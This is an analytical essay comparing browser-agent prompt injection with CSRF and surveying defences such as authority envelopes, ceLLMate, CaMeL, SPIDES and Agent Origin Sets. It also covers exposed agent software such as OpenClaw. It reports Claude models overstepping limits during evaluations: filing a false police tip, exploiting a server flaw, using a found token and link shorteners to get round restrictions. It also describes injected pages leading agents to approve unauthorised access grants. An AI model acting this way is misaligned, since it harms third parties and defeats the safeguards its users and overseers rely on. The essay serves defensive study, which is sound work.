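Web developers have dealt with a confused deputy in the browser before, and their defences removed most of the opportunities for forged requests. It is tempting to expect the same for agents. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

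1. The agent holds authority that its task does not need.
2. A third party can choose the agent's action.
3. Someone can tell a wanted request from an unwanted one.
4. So the cures for CSRF will work for agents too.

Trail of Bits reasons similarly when it recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents instead of inventing new protections. The third premise is the weakest, though.

### Does the agent have more authority than it needs?

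Many tasks clearly don't require access to every account the user is logged in to. Chaikin and Sahib point out that summarising a Reddit discussion doesn't require access to Gmail. Comet had that access only because the user was logged in to Gmail in the same browser. CSRF also relies on the user being logged in to another site in the same browser, a problem that the SameSite cookie attribute addresses.

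Maria's task is different because the agent can't change a firewall rule without an administrator's session. But that session would also let it create accounts or open the whole network, so the first premise holds here too.

Removing the excess authority would limit the damage a misled agent could do, but it would not ensure that the agent did what Maria wanted. Even if the agent could change only the address in that one rule, a stranger who tampered with the supplier's support page could list their own address there. The agent would then let the stranger in, using only the authority the task requires.

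### Can a third party choose the action?

The attacks on Comet and Atlas support the second premise, but prompt injection gives the attacker less control than CSRF does. A CSRF attacker decides every detail of the forged request, and the browser sends it as written. A prompt injection attacker can only write text and hope that the model follows it, and three of the four most capable products refused to do so in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple test. Still, the attacker can leave the text on a public page for any agent that visits, and needs only some of them to follow it.

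The larger problem is that an agent can do something unwanted without any attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company found in its Claude models:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
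- Claude used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

The clearest example for web forms happened on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on a police page about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude left the name and contact fields empty and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

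There was no hostile page behind the request, so a check for forged requests would have found nothing wrong.

The other cases mostly followed a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (박, 2026). Claude could not complete an ordinary task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. In one case it found an access token in the settings of a local government's map site and used it to request the data directly. The first premise does not cover this case because it concerns only the authority an agent starts with, and this agent gained more during the task.

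These cases are limited evidence about agents like Maria's. The police form required no login, and as far as Anthropic knows, none of the cases involved customers' data. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It also runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, which reveals rare behaviour that a single user might never see. But most of the tasks were things people ask of agents every day, such as searching the web, collecting data and filling in forms.

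Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about the target and the permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, though it accepts that real users often give vague tasks. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Users of a browser agent can't do the same, because they want the agent to use the web.

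### Who can tell a wanted request from an unwanted one?

The defences against CSRF checked where a request came from as a substitute for checking what the user wanted. This worked well as long as only a person operated the console's own page, because the user had almost certainly chosen to send any request that came from it.

An agent breaks this connection. Suppose hidden text on the supplier's page persuades Maria's agent to add a rule for a stranger. The agent opens the console, finds the genuine form, fills it in and presses Save:

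| What the firewall receives | Request forged by a hostile page | Request from a misled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-forgery token | Missing | Present and valid |
| Origin header | Names the hostile site | Names the console |
| Sec-Fetch-Site header | "cross-site" | "same-origin" |
| Session cookie set to Lax or Strict | Browser withholds it | Browser sends it |

If Maria had added the rule herself, the firewall would have received the same things listed in the last column. The defences still correctly identify the page the request came from, but they no longer show who decided to send it. Clickjacking got past tokens for much the same reason.

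A browser could add a label to show that an agent pressed the button. The firewall could then refuse all agents, or let them read settings but not change them. But the label would be the same for the change Maria asked for and the one the stranger wanted, because the same agent makes both.

Maria would recognise the wrong rule if she saw it before the agent saved it. But she may not be watching, since she gave the agent the job to avoid doing it herself.

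The only remaining check is the model, which receives both her request and the page. It could in principle detect that she never asked for this rule. Claude, Gemini and Comet did something similar when they refused to follow the test page's instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that nobody should depend on models to do this.

### "Inherently confusable"

In December 2025 David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, set out its case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He had noticed that many security professionals thought of prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, an old attack on databases, and he considers that comparison dangerous.

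SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can write text that the database runs as part of the command. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text.

A language model has no such separation. It predicts what comes next in a single sequence of text, which includes both Maria's request and the supplier's page. Developers can mark the page as untrusted, train the model to give priority to its user, or try to detect suspicious text. David C describes all of these as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that does not have one.

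David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it declare whose authority it is using, as Tymshare did. A model cannot reliably do this because it keeps no dependable record of whose words led to an action. He concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and that a language model may not suit a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

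Because of how models work, there is no guarantee that they will resist prompt injection, but we can't infer from this how often they will fail. Training could make failures very rare, and people can be fooled too, as phishing shows. David C's view is compatible with this, since he writes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated and recommends techniques that make it harder. However, an attacker chooses the text, so a model that fails once in 100,000 ordinary pages may fail much more often on a page that someone has spent a week refining.

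David C recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. He says it took a decade of break-ins to bring about better defaults. He fears the same will happen with language models but that, unlike SQL injection, the problem won't end with a complete fix.

### A check outside the model

If the model can be confused, the check can be done outside it. CSRF tokens, for example, let a firewall reject forged requests by comparing two strings, so browsers didn't have to recognise hostile pages.

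David C recommends this approach for agents. He wants designers to rely on safeguards that follow fixed rules and contain no language model, so that they limit what the system can do even after an injection succeeds. One simple rule he cites is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Maria's agent could do only what the supplier may do while it reads the supplier's page, so it could not change her firewall.

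Chaikin and Sahib also want a check outside the model, but theirs would compare each action with the user's request. The software around the model is well placed to do this because it can keep Maria's original words separate from everything the agent reads later, and it receives each action before the browser performs it.

How well such a comparison works depends on what Maria asked for. If she types the new address herself, the software can compare the rule with her request character by character, and text on a web page can't change the result. If she asks the agent to find the address on the supplier's page, the software can still reject a new administrator account or a change to a different rule, but it can't check the address against her request, which doesn't contain it. If she tells the agent to read the supplier's email and do whatever it says, almost any action could be one she wanted.

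The third premise is true for some tasks and false for others, so the argument's conclusion needs to be narrower. Tokens and SameSite will not protect Maria from her own agent, though she still needs them against hostile pages. The practice of putting the check in a component that the attacker's text cannot influence also applies to agents.

The extended same-origin policy that Trail of Bits proposes is one such check, and it shows how hard it is to find a good rule. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. If the list were empty, the agent could send requests to any origin. If it held one origin, the agent could send requests only there. If it held two or more, the agent could send none, because nobody could tell which one had influenced the model.

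This rule would have stopped the attack that fetched private data from another site. It would also stop Maria's task, since the agent has to read the supplier's page and then change a setting on the firewall. It would still allow part of the Instagram attack, because the hostile message and the user's contacts come from the same origin. Trail of Bits notes that an agent able to use the page could send the stolen names through Instagram's own chat. The rule fails in both cases because it depends on the number of origins, not on what the user asked for.

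## Checking an agent's action against the user's task

With anti-forgery tokens, the server checks a request before carrying it out. Likewise, the system that carries out an agent's consequential request should first check that the user's task called for it. Maria's firewall, for example, would compare a new rule with what she had asked the agent to do. Several research groups built checks of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Their designs differ in where the check happens and who specifies what the agent may do.

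### A list fixed before the agent starts

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested the simplest version on two actions that give an outsider lasting access to an account. One is approving an access grant, which lets another company's app use the account's data. The other is registering a webhook, a web address to which a service sends updates on the account's activity from then on.

In the first scenario, the user asks an agent to read a page about exporting billing data and summarise the next steps. The attacker has planted a two-sentence note on the page that presents an access approval as a required first step. The note links to the service's real approval screen, where an app named Billing Export Helper requests access to an account named Billing Workspace. In the second scenario, the user asks the agent to complete the pending setup tasks in a guide, and the attacker has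 added a webhook address to the guide.

Hossen ran agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs, of which 53 involved access grants and 20 involved webhooks. When a harmless note replaced the hostile one, no agent sent a request for such an action in 92 runs. The approval screen did not stop the agents, although it displayed a code containing the word "privileged" and one version asked the reader to review the request before approving it.

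All 73 runs used a direct note in plain view. On an earlier version of the pages, GPT-5.4 approved the grant in 4 of 10 runs, and a vaguer note in small print worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10.

Hossen then added an instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt saying that only the user's task, not text on web pages, could authorise a grant. The grant still went through in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instruction, it went through in only 1 of 10 runs on the earlier pages, whose addresses and code labelled the parties' roles. Ten runs give only a rough rate, but a developer who had tested the instruction only on the labelled pages would have thought it nearly solved the problem.

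The defence that worked, which Hossen calls the authority envelope, is a list of exactly the grants that the user's task authorises. Each entry names the app, the account and the extent of the access, or the address for a webhook. The service receives the list before the agent starts and completes only requests that match an entry. Nothing the agent reads later can change the list. If the user asks only for a summary, the list is empty.

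The list did not make the agents harder to mislead. They sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, often more than once, but the service rejected all 103 requests. The service also completed the action in all 73 control runs where the user's task named that action.

The 70 rejections are unsurprising, because the list was empty in all of those runs and a service that refused everything would have scored the same. A near-miss test is more informative. The user authorised Billing Export Helper for an account named Billing Workspace Archive, but the page showed a request for access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs. If the list had named only the app, the service would have accepted Claude's five approvals, so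 the protection depends on how specific the entries are.

A rejection also doesn't end the attack. In 49 of the 53 access-grant runs that the service blocked, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the request. A user who does so gives the attacker the access that the agent could not, and the service can't block the approval because it really comes from the account holder. Hossen therefore wants the service to send its decision directly to the user instead of relying on the agent's summary.

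### Who writes the list?

The study used two models and a server on the researcher's own computer, with no login and 5 to 10 runs for most combinations. A more serious limit is that Hossen specified the permissions in advance, either by writing them beside the task or by using a program that recognised two fixed forms of request. The program returned an empty list for everything else, and people who use agents don't phrase their requests in fixed forms.

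Maria's request, for example, doesn't contain the supplier's new address. Under Hossen's policy the list would be empty, and the firewall would reject the new rule whether the address was the supplier's or a stranger's. Maria could look up the address and give the agent a more specific task, but finding the address was part of what she wanted the agent to do.

A language model could instead work out the permissions from ordinary language. In *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), a model extracts permissions from the user's request and must quote the words that support each one. Before each action, a model predicts what the action would commit the user to, such as a purchase or a subscription, and judges whether the task authorises it. Google's guidance for agent developers (Chrome for Developers, 2026) recommends "critics", models that compare a planned action with the user's request.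 A critic typically doesn't see the web content that may have misled the agent, but it can still misjudge what the user wanted, and Google classes critics as probabilistic safeguards.

### ceLLMate: checking requests in the browser

Hossen's check needs the service's cooperation during every task. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) puts the check in the browser, where it examines each request before the browser sends it. It checks requests rather than clicks because the same click might open an email or delete it, depending on what is on the screen, but the request that follows has a definite effect.

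A site's developers, or someone else the user trusts, publish an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to actions such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order. They also write policies, such as one that allows orders up to a chosen amount. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the smallest set of policies that covers it. The user confirms the selection, and the browser then blocks any action those policies don't allow.

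Three leading models chose the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks in each category tested. In a trial on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, the researchers replaced the agent with scripts that attempted 12 harmful actions, such as deleting projects. The browser blocked all 12, but the policies allowed none of them, so the trial confirms only that the blocking works.

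Meng and colleagues accept that ceLLMate can't prevent the misuse of a permitted action. It could stop Maria's agent from creating an administrator account, but if she had allowed the agent to edit the supplier's rule, the agent could still save a stranger's address in that rule.

### CaMeL: following the data

Catching a wrong address in an allowed rule requires knowing where the address came from. Information-flow control methods track the source of each piece of data and limit where a program may send it or what the program may use it for.

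CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, applies this to AI agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it, such as an email address.
3. The software that runs the plan tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
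4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the tagged values against policies written as code, and allows or refuses the step.

Hostile text can't add a step to the plan, but it can alter a value, which the policies then have to catch. Someone, most likely the agent's developer, has to write these policies for each tool. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the complete plan before it runs, which can enforce rules about order, such as getting approval before cutting a computer off from the network.

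CaMeL suits tools with a fixed meaning, such as one that sends an email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that click and type, but had to leave out its policies because a click means different things on different screens. The planner also can't see the screen, so it has to predict what might appear. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for tasks with fixed tools. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker could still trick it into taking the wrong branch, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

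*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes UCM, a system that lets the agent look at a page but replaces the parts strangers could have written, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a separate model about the hidden text, but the answer must be a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so it can't contain an instruction. An attacker might still persuade the separate model to give a false answer, such as reporting that a minor problem is critical.

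### SPIDES: rules for clicks and forms

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines hiding content with rules about what the agent may do after seeing it. The user lists the origins whose operators they trust. Those operators label the elements of their pages with whether they vouch for the content and who may receive it. Content from every other origin counts as untrusted.

On a shop's page, for example, the product name and price might be trusted and public, a customer's review untrusted, and the saved card number readable only by the user and the shop. The agent sees the name and price, with placeholders for the review and the card number. It can pass a placeholder to a separate model that has no tools, or ask to see the content itself. If it reads the review, the software treats everything it does afterwards as possibly influenced by a stranger.

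The rules depend on the kind of action and where it takes place:

| Action | When the agent may do it without asking |
|---|---|
| Read a page | Always |
| Fill in a field without submitting it | If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent or the text, or if the site may receive the data |
| Click, submit a form or open a page on a trusted site | Only if nothing untrusted has influenced the action |
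| Click, submit a form or open a page on any other site | Same rule as for filling in a field |
| Run code in a page | Never |

The rule for clicks is stricter on trusted sites because SPIDES assumes that users have accounts only there, so a click might use the account's authority. If an action breaks a rule, the software asks the user to approve it, unless the action is code, which it blocks.

Suppose Maria has listed both the firewall and her supplier's site. If the supplier vouches for the address on its support page, the agent can save it without asking. If the agent reads a different address in a visitor's comment, it needs Maria's approval before it can press Save.

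The researchers tested SPIDES on MicroNet, an artificial web of 28 sites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They used five models and assumed a very strong attacker. In 50 of the attacks, which contained hostile instructions, the attacker could choose the model's next actions as soon as the model read the text. The other six planted false data for the model to act on. The table gives the range across the five models, with whole-number figures calculated from the paper's breakdowns:

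| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57–96% | 58–91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58–93% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 43–68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SPIDES reduced task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points on three of the models. On Claude Opus 5.5 it raised completion from 58% to 67%, because it hid login details that had led the model provider's safety filters to block some tasks. It also roughly doubled the cost of a task.

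UCM's low figures partly reflect the choice of attacks. It stopped all 50 attacks that used instructions, but the six with false data succeeded up to 63.3% of the time:

(6 × 0.633) ÷ 56 ≈ 0.068

A benchmark with more false data would have made UCM look much worse.

The great strength of SPIDES is that its 0% doesn't depend on the model resisting prompt injection. It does depend on every label on MicroNet being correct and on the simulated user refusing every unsafe request for approval. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, so a careless user could let an attack through. An extended version of UCM that never asks the user also blocked every attack, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES on all five models.

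### Why the same-origin policy is the wrong rule

SOPGuard, the weakest of the three defences on MicroNet, extends the same-origin policy to agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, 2026) designed it after measuring how often agents carry private data from one site to another. Hostile text on the second site led ChatGPT Atlas and Comet to transfer private data in roughly 60–70% of runs. This is stronger evidence against Comet than Roesner and Kohlbrenner had, since none of their injections worked on it.

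SOPGuard labels data with its origin and keeps the label when the agent summarises or rewrites the data. If the agent tries to enter the data on a site with a different origin, the browser asks the user first. On the researchers' own benchmark, which tested only leaks between origins, this stopped every leak and slowed the browser by about 2–6%.

Zverev and colleagues argue that the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect an agent's user, and give an example of each failure:

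- It is not sufficient because one origin can hold both private and public information. In one attack, a message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile on the same network. SOPGuard asked for no approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped it every time, because the hostile message had influenced the click that would have saved the profile.
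- It is not necessary because many harmless tasks cross origins. In one task, the agent had to check a discount on one site against the regular price on another, which meant carrying the product's name between them. SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs for approval. SPIDES needed no approval in 21.

The origin-counting rule that Trail of Bits proposed has the same two weaknesses.

The SPIDES team made the comparison between SPIDES and its rivals and also built the benchmark, although Zverev also co-wrote UCM. The two examples against SOPGuard follow from how its rule works, so they hold regardless of who chose them.

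### What each design needs from other people

| Design | What it checks | Who must supply the rules or labels |
|---|---|---|
| Authority envelope | Whether a request matches the list for the task | The user's side sends the list and the service accepts it |
| ceLLMate | Whether the task's policies allow a request | Site developers or a trusted third party, with the user's confirmation |
| CaMeL | Whether a tool may use these values | Whoever writes policies for the agent's tools |
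| SOPGuard | Whether data is moving to another origin | Nobody in advance, but the user approves each transfer |
| UCM | What the agent may read | Site operators, or a model that guesses the labels |
| SPIDES | Whether untrusted data influenced an action and who may receive private data | Site operators, and the user's list of trusted sites |

A website can adopt anti-forgery tokens on its own, because its server issues and checks them. Most of the designs for agents need two parties to cooperate. An authority envelope works only if the agent's software sends it and the service checks it, and the service also has to recognize when an agent is using the session. Labels on a page have no effect unless the agent's software reads them.

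A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both, as Hossen points out, so it could start immediately. For the open web, the work per site seems modest. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 labelling rules per site for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. Meng and colleagues compare writing an agent sitemap to writing technical documentation, and note that developers already maintain similar files for browsers and search engines.

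Few developers adopted SameSite while it was voluntary, which gives less reason for optimism that sites will label untrusted content. Some operators may also have a reason not to label it, since a site that sells advertising would be marking its own customers' ads as untrusted.

SameSite became widespread when browsers began applying it to sites that hadn't configured it, so each design's default behavior matters when an operator supplies nothing. Hossen's list stays empty and the service refuses the request. ceLLMate gives no extra protection for actions missing from a sitemap. SPIDES treats an unlabelled element on a trusted site as both trusted and public, so a shop that never labels its reviews would expose the agent to all of them.

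Standards for agents' tools take a more cautious approach, at least for actions. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), an agent should assume that an unlabelled tool can change something. Chrome's developers recommend the same assumption for WebMCP, a proposed way for websites to offer tools to agents in the browser. They also ask sites to mark tools that return untrusted content or take consequential actions (Chrome for Developers, 2026). These marks are optional, and WebMCP was still in a trial in September 2026.

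If operators don't provide labels, a model can guess them. Nikolić and colleagues had a model infer the labels from a page's structure, with all the text removed so that hostile text could not influence it. The model missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but it missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10.5% on GitLab. The security guarantee does not hold wherever the model misses a group.

Web frameworks and content management systems are better placed to supply labels by default, as frameworks did with tokens. WordPress already records which text came from a visitor's comment and which from the site's owner, so one release could label the comments on a very large number of sites. Meng and colleagues built their GitLab sitemap from Rails's list of the application's actions, and suggest generating sitemaps automatically for other popular frameworks.

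Administrative consoles may need less labelling than most websites. Much of the text on a router's settings page comes from its maker or owner, so treating unlabelled text as trusted does less harm there than on a page of reviews. If an agent's developer built in SPIDES, the owner of an old router could add the router's origin to the trusted list and get some protection without an update from the maker. If the agent had read a stranger's text elsewhere, it would need the owner's approval to change a router setting. The router's wireless password would still count as public because nobody had labelled it.

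## Limiting what an agent can reach, and safe defaults for agent software

Checking each action requires someone to write permissions, policies or labels. Keeping the agent away from the console is simpler. If Maria's firewall requires a login that her agent doesn't have, no text on a web page can make the agent change a firewall rule. Directive 23-02, CISA's order to take consoles off the internet, is based on the same idea.

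### Browsing without the user's logins

The strictest option is to keep the agent logged out while it browses. In tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, the agent in ChatGPT Atlas saw personalised pages only after they switched it to a "logged in" state. If Maria's agent stayed logged out, it could read her supplier's public support page but would see only a login form on her firewall, so she would have to enter the new address herself.

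The switch is a persistent setting, so if Maria turns it on for one task and forgets to turn it off, the agent has her logins in later tasks too. It would be safer for the browser to return to the logged-out state after each task.

If an agent's browser runs on an office computer, a console that accepts every request from the office network will accept the agent's requests too, even when the agent is logged out.

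### Separate profiles, accounts and tokens

A browser profile has its own cookies, so an agent in a separate profile is logged in only where the user has logged it in. Maria could create a profile that is logged in only to the firewall. A hostile page could still send the agent to her webmail, but the agent would find only a login form. Setup takes a few minutes, and she has to log in again whenever the session ends.

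Inside that profile, the agent can still do anything to the firewall that Maria can. If the console supports limited roles, a separate account can restrict the agent, for example by letting it edit addresses but not create users. The firewall's log would then also show which changes the agent made. Many home routers have only one administrator account, so their owners can't do this.

An access token can limit access further. It is a secret string that a service issues to a program, with a list of permitted actions (the scope) and often an expiry time. A session cookie usually gives a program all of the user's permissions, while a token might only let it read one calendar for one hour. If the service offers only full-access tokens, however, the user must either grant full access or not give the program a token.

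Programs that connect many services hold many tokens and passwords. The most common one on the public internet is n8n, which links AI models to tools such as Slack and Google Drive. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that Censys found 113,926 exposed n8n servers. Of those whose version it could read, 76.1% ran a release affected by at least one critical flaw. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, quotes Censys as saying that a break-in at one of them "can expose far more than the platform itself". Short expiry times on the stored tokens and passwords would limit how long a thief could use them.

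### Blocked sites

Vendors can also keep agents away from whole categories of sites. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks, according to Roesner and Kohlbrenner. A block protects people who have never thought about the risk, but it also stops an agent from downloading a bank statement for someone who wants it to.

A category block covers only the sites the vendor has thought of, and a firewall at a private address in Maria's office probably isn't one of them. A block on banks also wouldn't have stopped the attack on Comet, which took a login code from the user's Gmail account.

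### Agent Origin Sets

Google wants Chrome to choose the permitted sites for each task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, with two lists:

- On read-only origins, the agent may read content but not click or type.
- On read-writable origins, it may do both.

For Maria's task, the supplier's site would be read-only and the firewall read-writable. If the supplier's page contained an advertisement from a third origin, Chrome would not show it to the model. The agent could copy the new address into the firewall, but it couldn't post her firewall rules on the supplier's site.

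The planning model, which reads web pages, proposes the origins. A separate gating function then decides whether each one is relevant to the task. Parker says that this function never sees untrusted web content, and that a variant of the model that compares actions with the user's goal decides whether the agent may open a new origin.

Google has published little about how Chrome decides which origins are relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome makes that decision and how well the method resists hostile input. In August, Berschadski (2026) repeated in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins, but added no detail about how it chooses them. Neither of Google's accounts gives an error rate.

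Even so, the design suggests some ways the choice could go wrong. Hostile text may already have misled the planning model when it proposes an origin. A gating function without access to the page can check little besides the address and the task, so a convincing imitation of the supplier's domain name might pass. When a request is vague, the relevant sites are as hard to identify as the wanted actions. And if the hostile text is on a site the task needs, as with the Instagram message in Trail of Bits' tests, the gating function would correctly admit that site.

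The first version was also incomplete, because Google started with only the read-writable list to see how the limits affected people's tasks. This may be why Gemini in Chrome still read embedded pages from other origins when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it about two months later. Berschadski does not say whether Google has since added the read-only list.

Chrome also has a fixed rule that the agent may open an address written by the model only if the address is known and public, since a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker. The address of Maria's firewall would probably fail this test, so she would have to open the console for the agent.

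### Booking a train from an email

The main objection to these limits is that an agent is useful because it can reach so much. Berschadski gives the example of a finance team whose agent logs in to several billing sites, collects the invoices and reconciles them. An agent that could reach only one of those sites couldn't do the job. People also can't always predict what a task will require, and working out the permissions might take longer than doing the task.

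But an agent can need access to many sites without needing full permissions on any of them. The finance team's agent has to download invoices, but it doesn't need permission to change the bank details the company sends payments to.

Suppose Maria is going to a trade fair. The organiser has emailed her the dates and the venue, and she asks her agent to book a return train. In her everyday browser, the agent would have her webmail, her bank and the firewall as well as the railway's site. The job needs much less:

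| What the job needs | Smallest access | What Maria gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and place | The text of the email, which she pastes into her request | The agent can't search her mailbox for later changes |
| Times and fares | The railway's public pages, logged out | She doesn't see her member's discount |
| Reservation | Her railway account, in a separate profile | She has to log in there once |
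| Payment | None, because she pays herself | The agent can't finish alone |
| Calendar entry | A token that can only add events and expires that day | She has to set up the token, if her calendar offers one |

Hidden instructions in the organiser's email could no longer make the agent fetch a login code from Maria's mailbox. They could still change the dates, so she should check the ticket before she pays. Instructions in an advertisement on the railway's site could also target the trips and personal details in her railway account.

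The example also shows that an origin can be too large a unit for granting access. If Maria put her webmail on Chrome's read-only list, the agent could see every message on the pages it read and pass what it saw to the railway's site. To search the mailbox, the agent would have to type, so Maria would have to make the webmail read-writable, which would also let the agent send messages in her name. She can avoid both problems by pasting in one email.

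I therefore expect narrow access to cause few problems for a job like this, where Maria knows beforehand what the agent needs. Access is much harder to narrow for an assistant that monitors someone's email all day and acts on whatever arrives, because there is no single task to base the limits on.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is one such assistant. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created it as open-source software that people run themselves and connect to their email, calendar and smart-home devices. It was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Users manage it through a web control page, which is an administrative console for the agent and everything the agent can use.

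The first release with this page came out on 5 January 2026, and six days later Censys saw two of the pages on the public internet, according to Pogorelec. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports more than 21,000 by the end of the month. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, ran its own query on Censys's data in March, and Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, gives the latest figure, apparently from July:

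| Date in 2026 | Exposed OpenClaw installations in Censys's data |
|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 |
| 31 January | 21,639 |
| 31 March | 63,070 |
| 7 April | 85,478 |
| July | More than 54,000 |

Other counts differ widely. The rating firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Counting installations instead of addresses therefore raises the total by 40%. By 12 February the firm's figure was over 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a study of autonomous agents, cites reports of about 500,000.

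Censys noted that most of the exposed pages still required a token for access. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 installations it found to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't mean OpenClaw caused those breaches.

### Did exposure fall?

CyberDesserts reported a fall of about 53% between February and the end of March. But it compared SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with a count from Censys's data, so the difference may come from how the two companies search. Censys's own figure was higher a week later.

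The better comparison is between Censys's counts for April and July:

1 − (54,000 ÷ 85,478) ≈ 0.37

The number of exposed OpenClaw installations therefore seems to have fallen by more than a third, but the size of the fall is uncertain because Censys may also have changed its method. Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses with exposed AI tools in a preview of its yearly report, but only 267,915 in the final report, even though it covered one more product. A stricter method could explain some of the apparent fall in OpenClaw installations.

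The counts also don't show why installations disappeared. Some owners probably closed their control pages after the warnings, and others may have lost interest in the program. Closing the page to the internet doesn't change the agent's permissions, as CyberDesserts points out, and hostile text in an email can still reach the agent.

Exposure of AI software in general did not fall. Censys's total for 44 products rose by 63% between October 2025 and July 2026.

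### CVE-2026-25253 and the defaults that changed

Owners were vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253 even if they kept the control page off the internet. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The control page connects to a gateway, the part of OpenClaw that runs the agent. A link could set which gateway the page used, and the page automatically connected to that gateway and sent it the owner's stored token.

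An attacker who got the owner to click a crafted link or visit a hostile site could collect the token, then use it to loosen the agent's restrictions and run commands on the owner's machine. As with MCP Inspector, the attack worked even if the gateway accepted connections only from that machine, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection.

Version 2026.1.29 changed the default so that the owner must confirm a new gateway address before the control page connects to it. This is safer, although an owner who confirms without checking the address can still expose the token.

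Later changes were more limited. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, included a sandbox to contain untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. It also added a local store for passwords and keys but does not encrypt them.

Trail of Bits then audited the program and confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The project fixed all the flaws it could act on. One lesson was that software must keep checking permissions while a long task runs. Otherwise an agent could keep reading a mailbox after the owner had revoked its access.

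### Tools built for one machine

Much AI software repeats the older pattern of tools that trusted everyone on a local network and then ended up on the internet. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, describes developers who assume a trusted network and leave the owner to provide one. It cites a scan of 320,102 reachable AI services across 15 products, many of which had neither a login nor encryption.

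One example is Ollama, which runs language models on machines from laptops to rented servers. If an exposed Ollama server has no login, strangers may be able to use its computing power and delete its models, as *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) explains. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, found no login on 1,652 of about 5,200 exposed Ollama servers, or roughly 32%. Open WebUI, a chat page for such models, had no login in 24 of about 12,000 cases, or 0.2%. Open WebUI is designed for several users with accounts, whereas Ollama was designed for programs on the same machine, which probably explains much of the gap.

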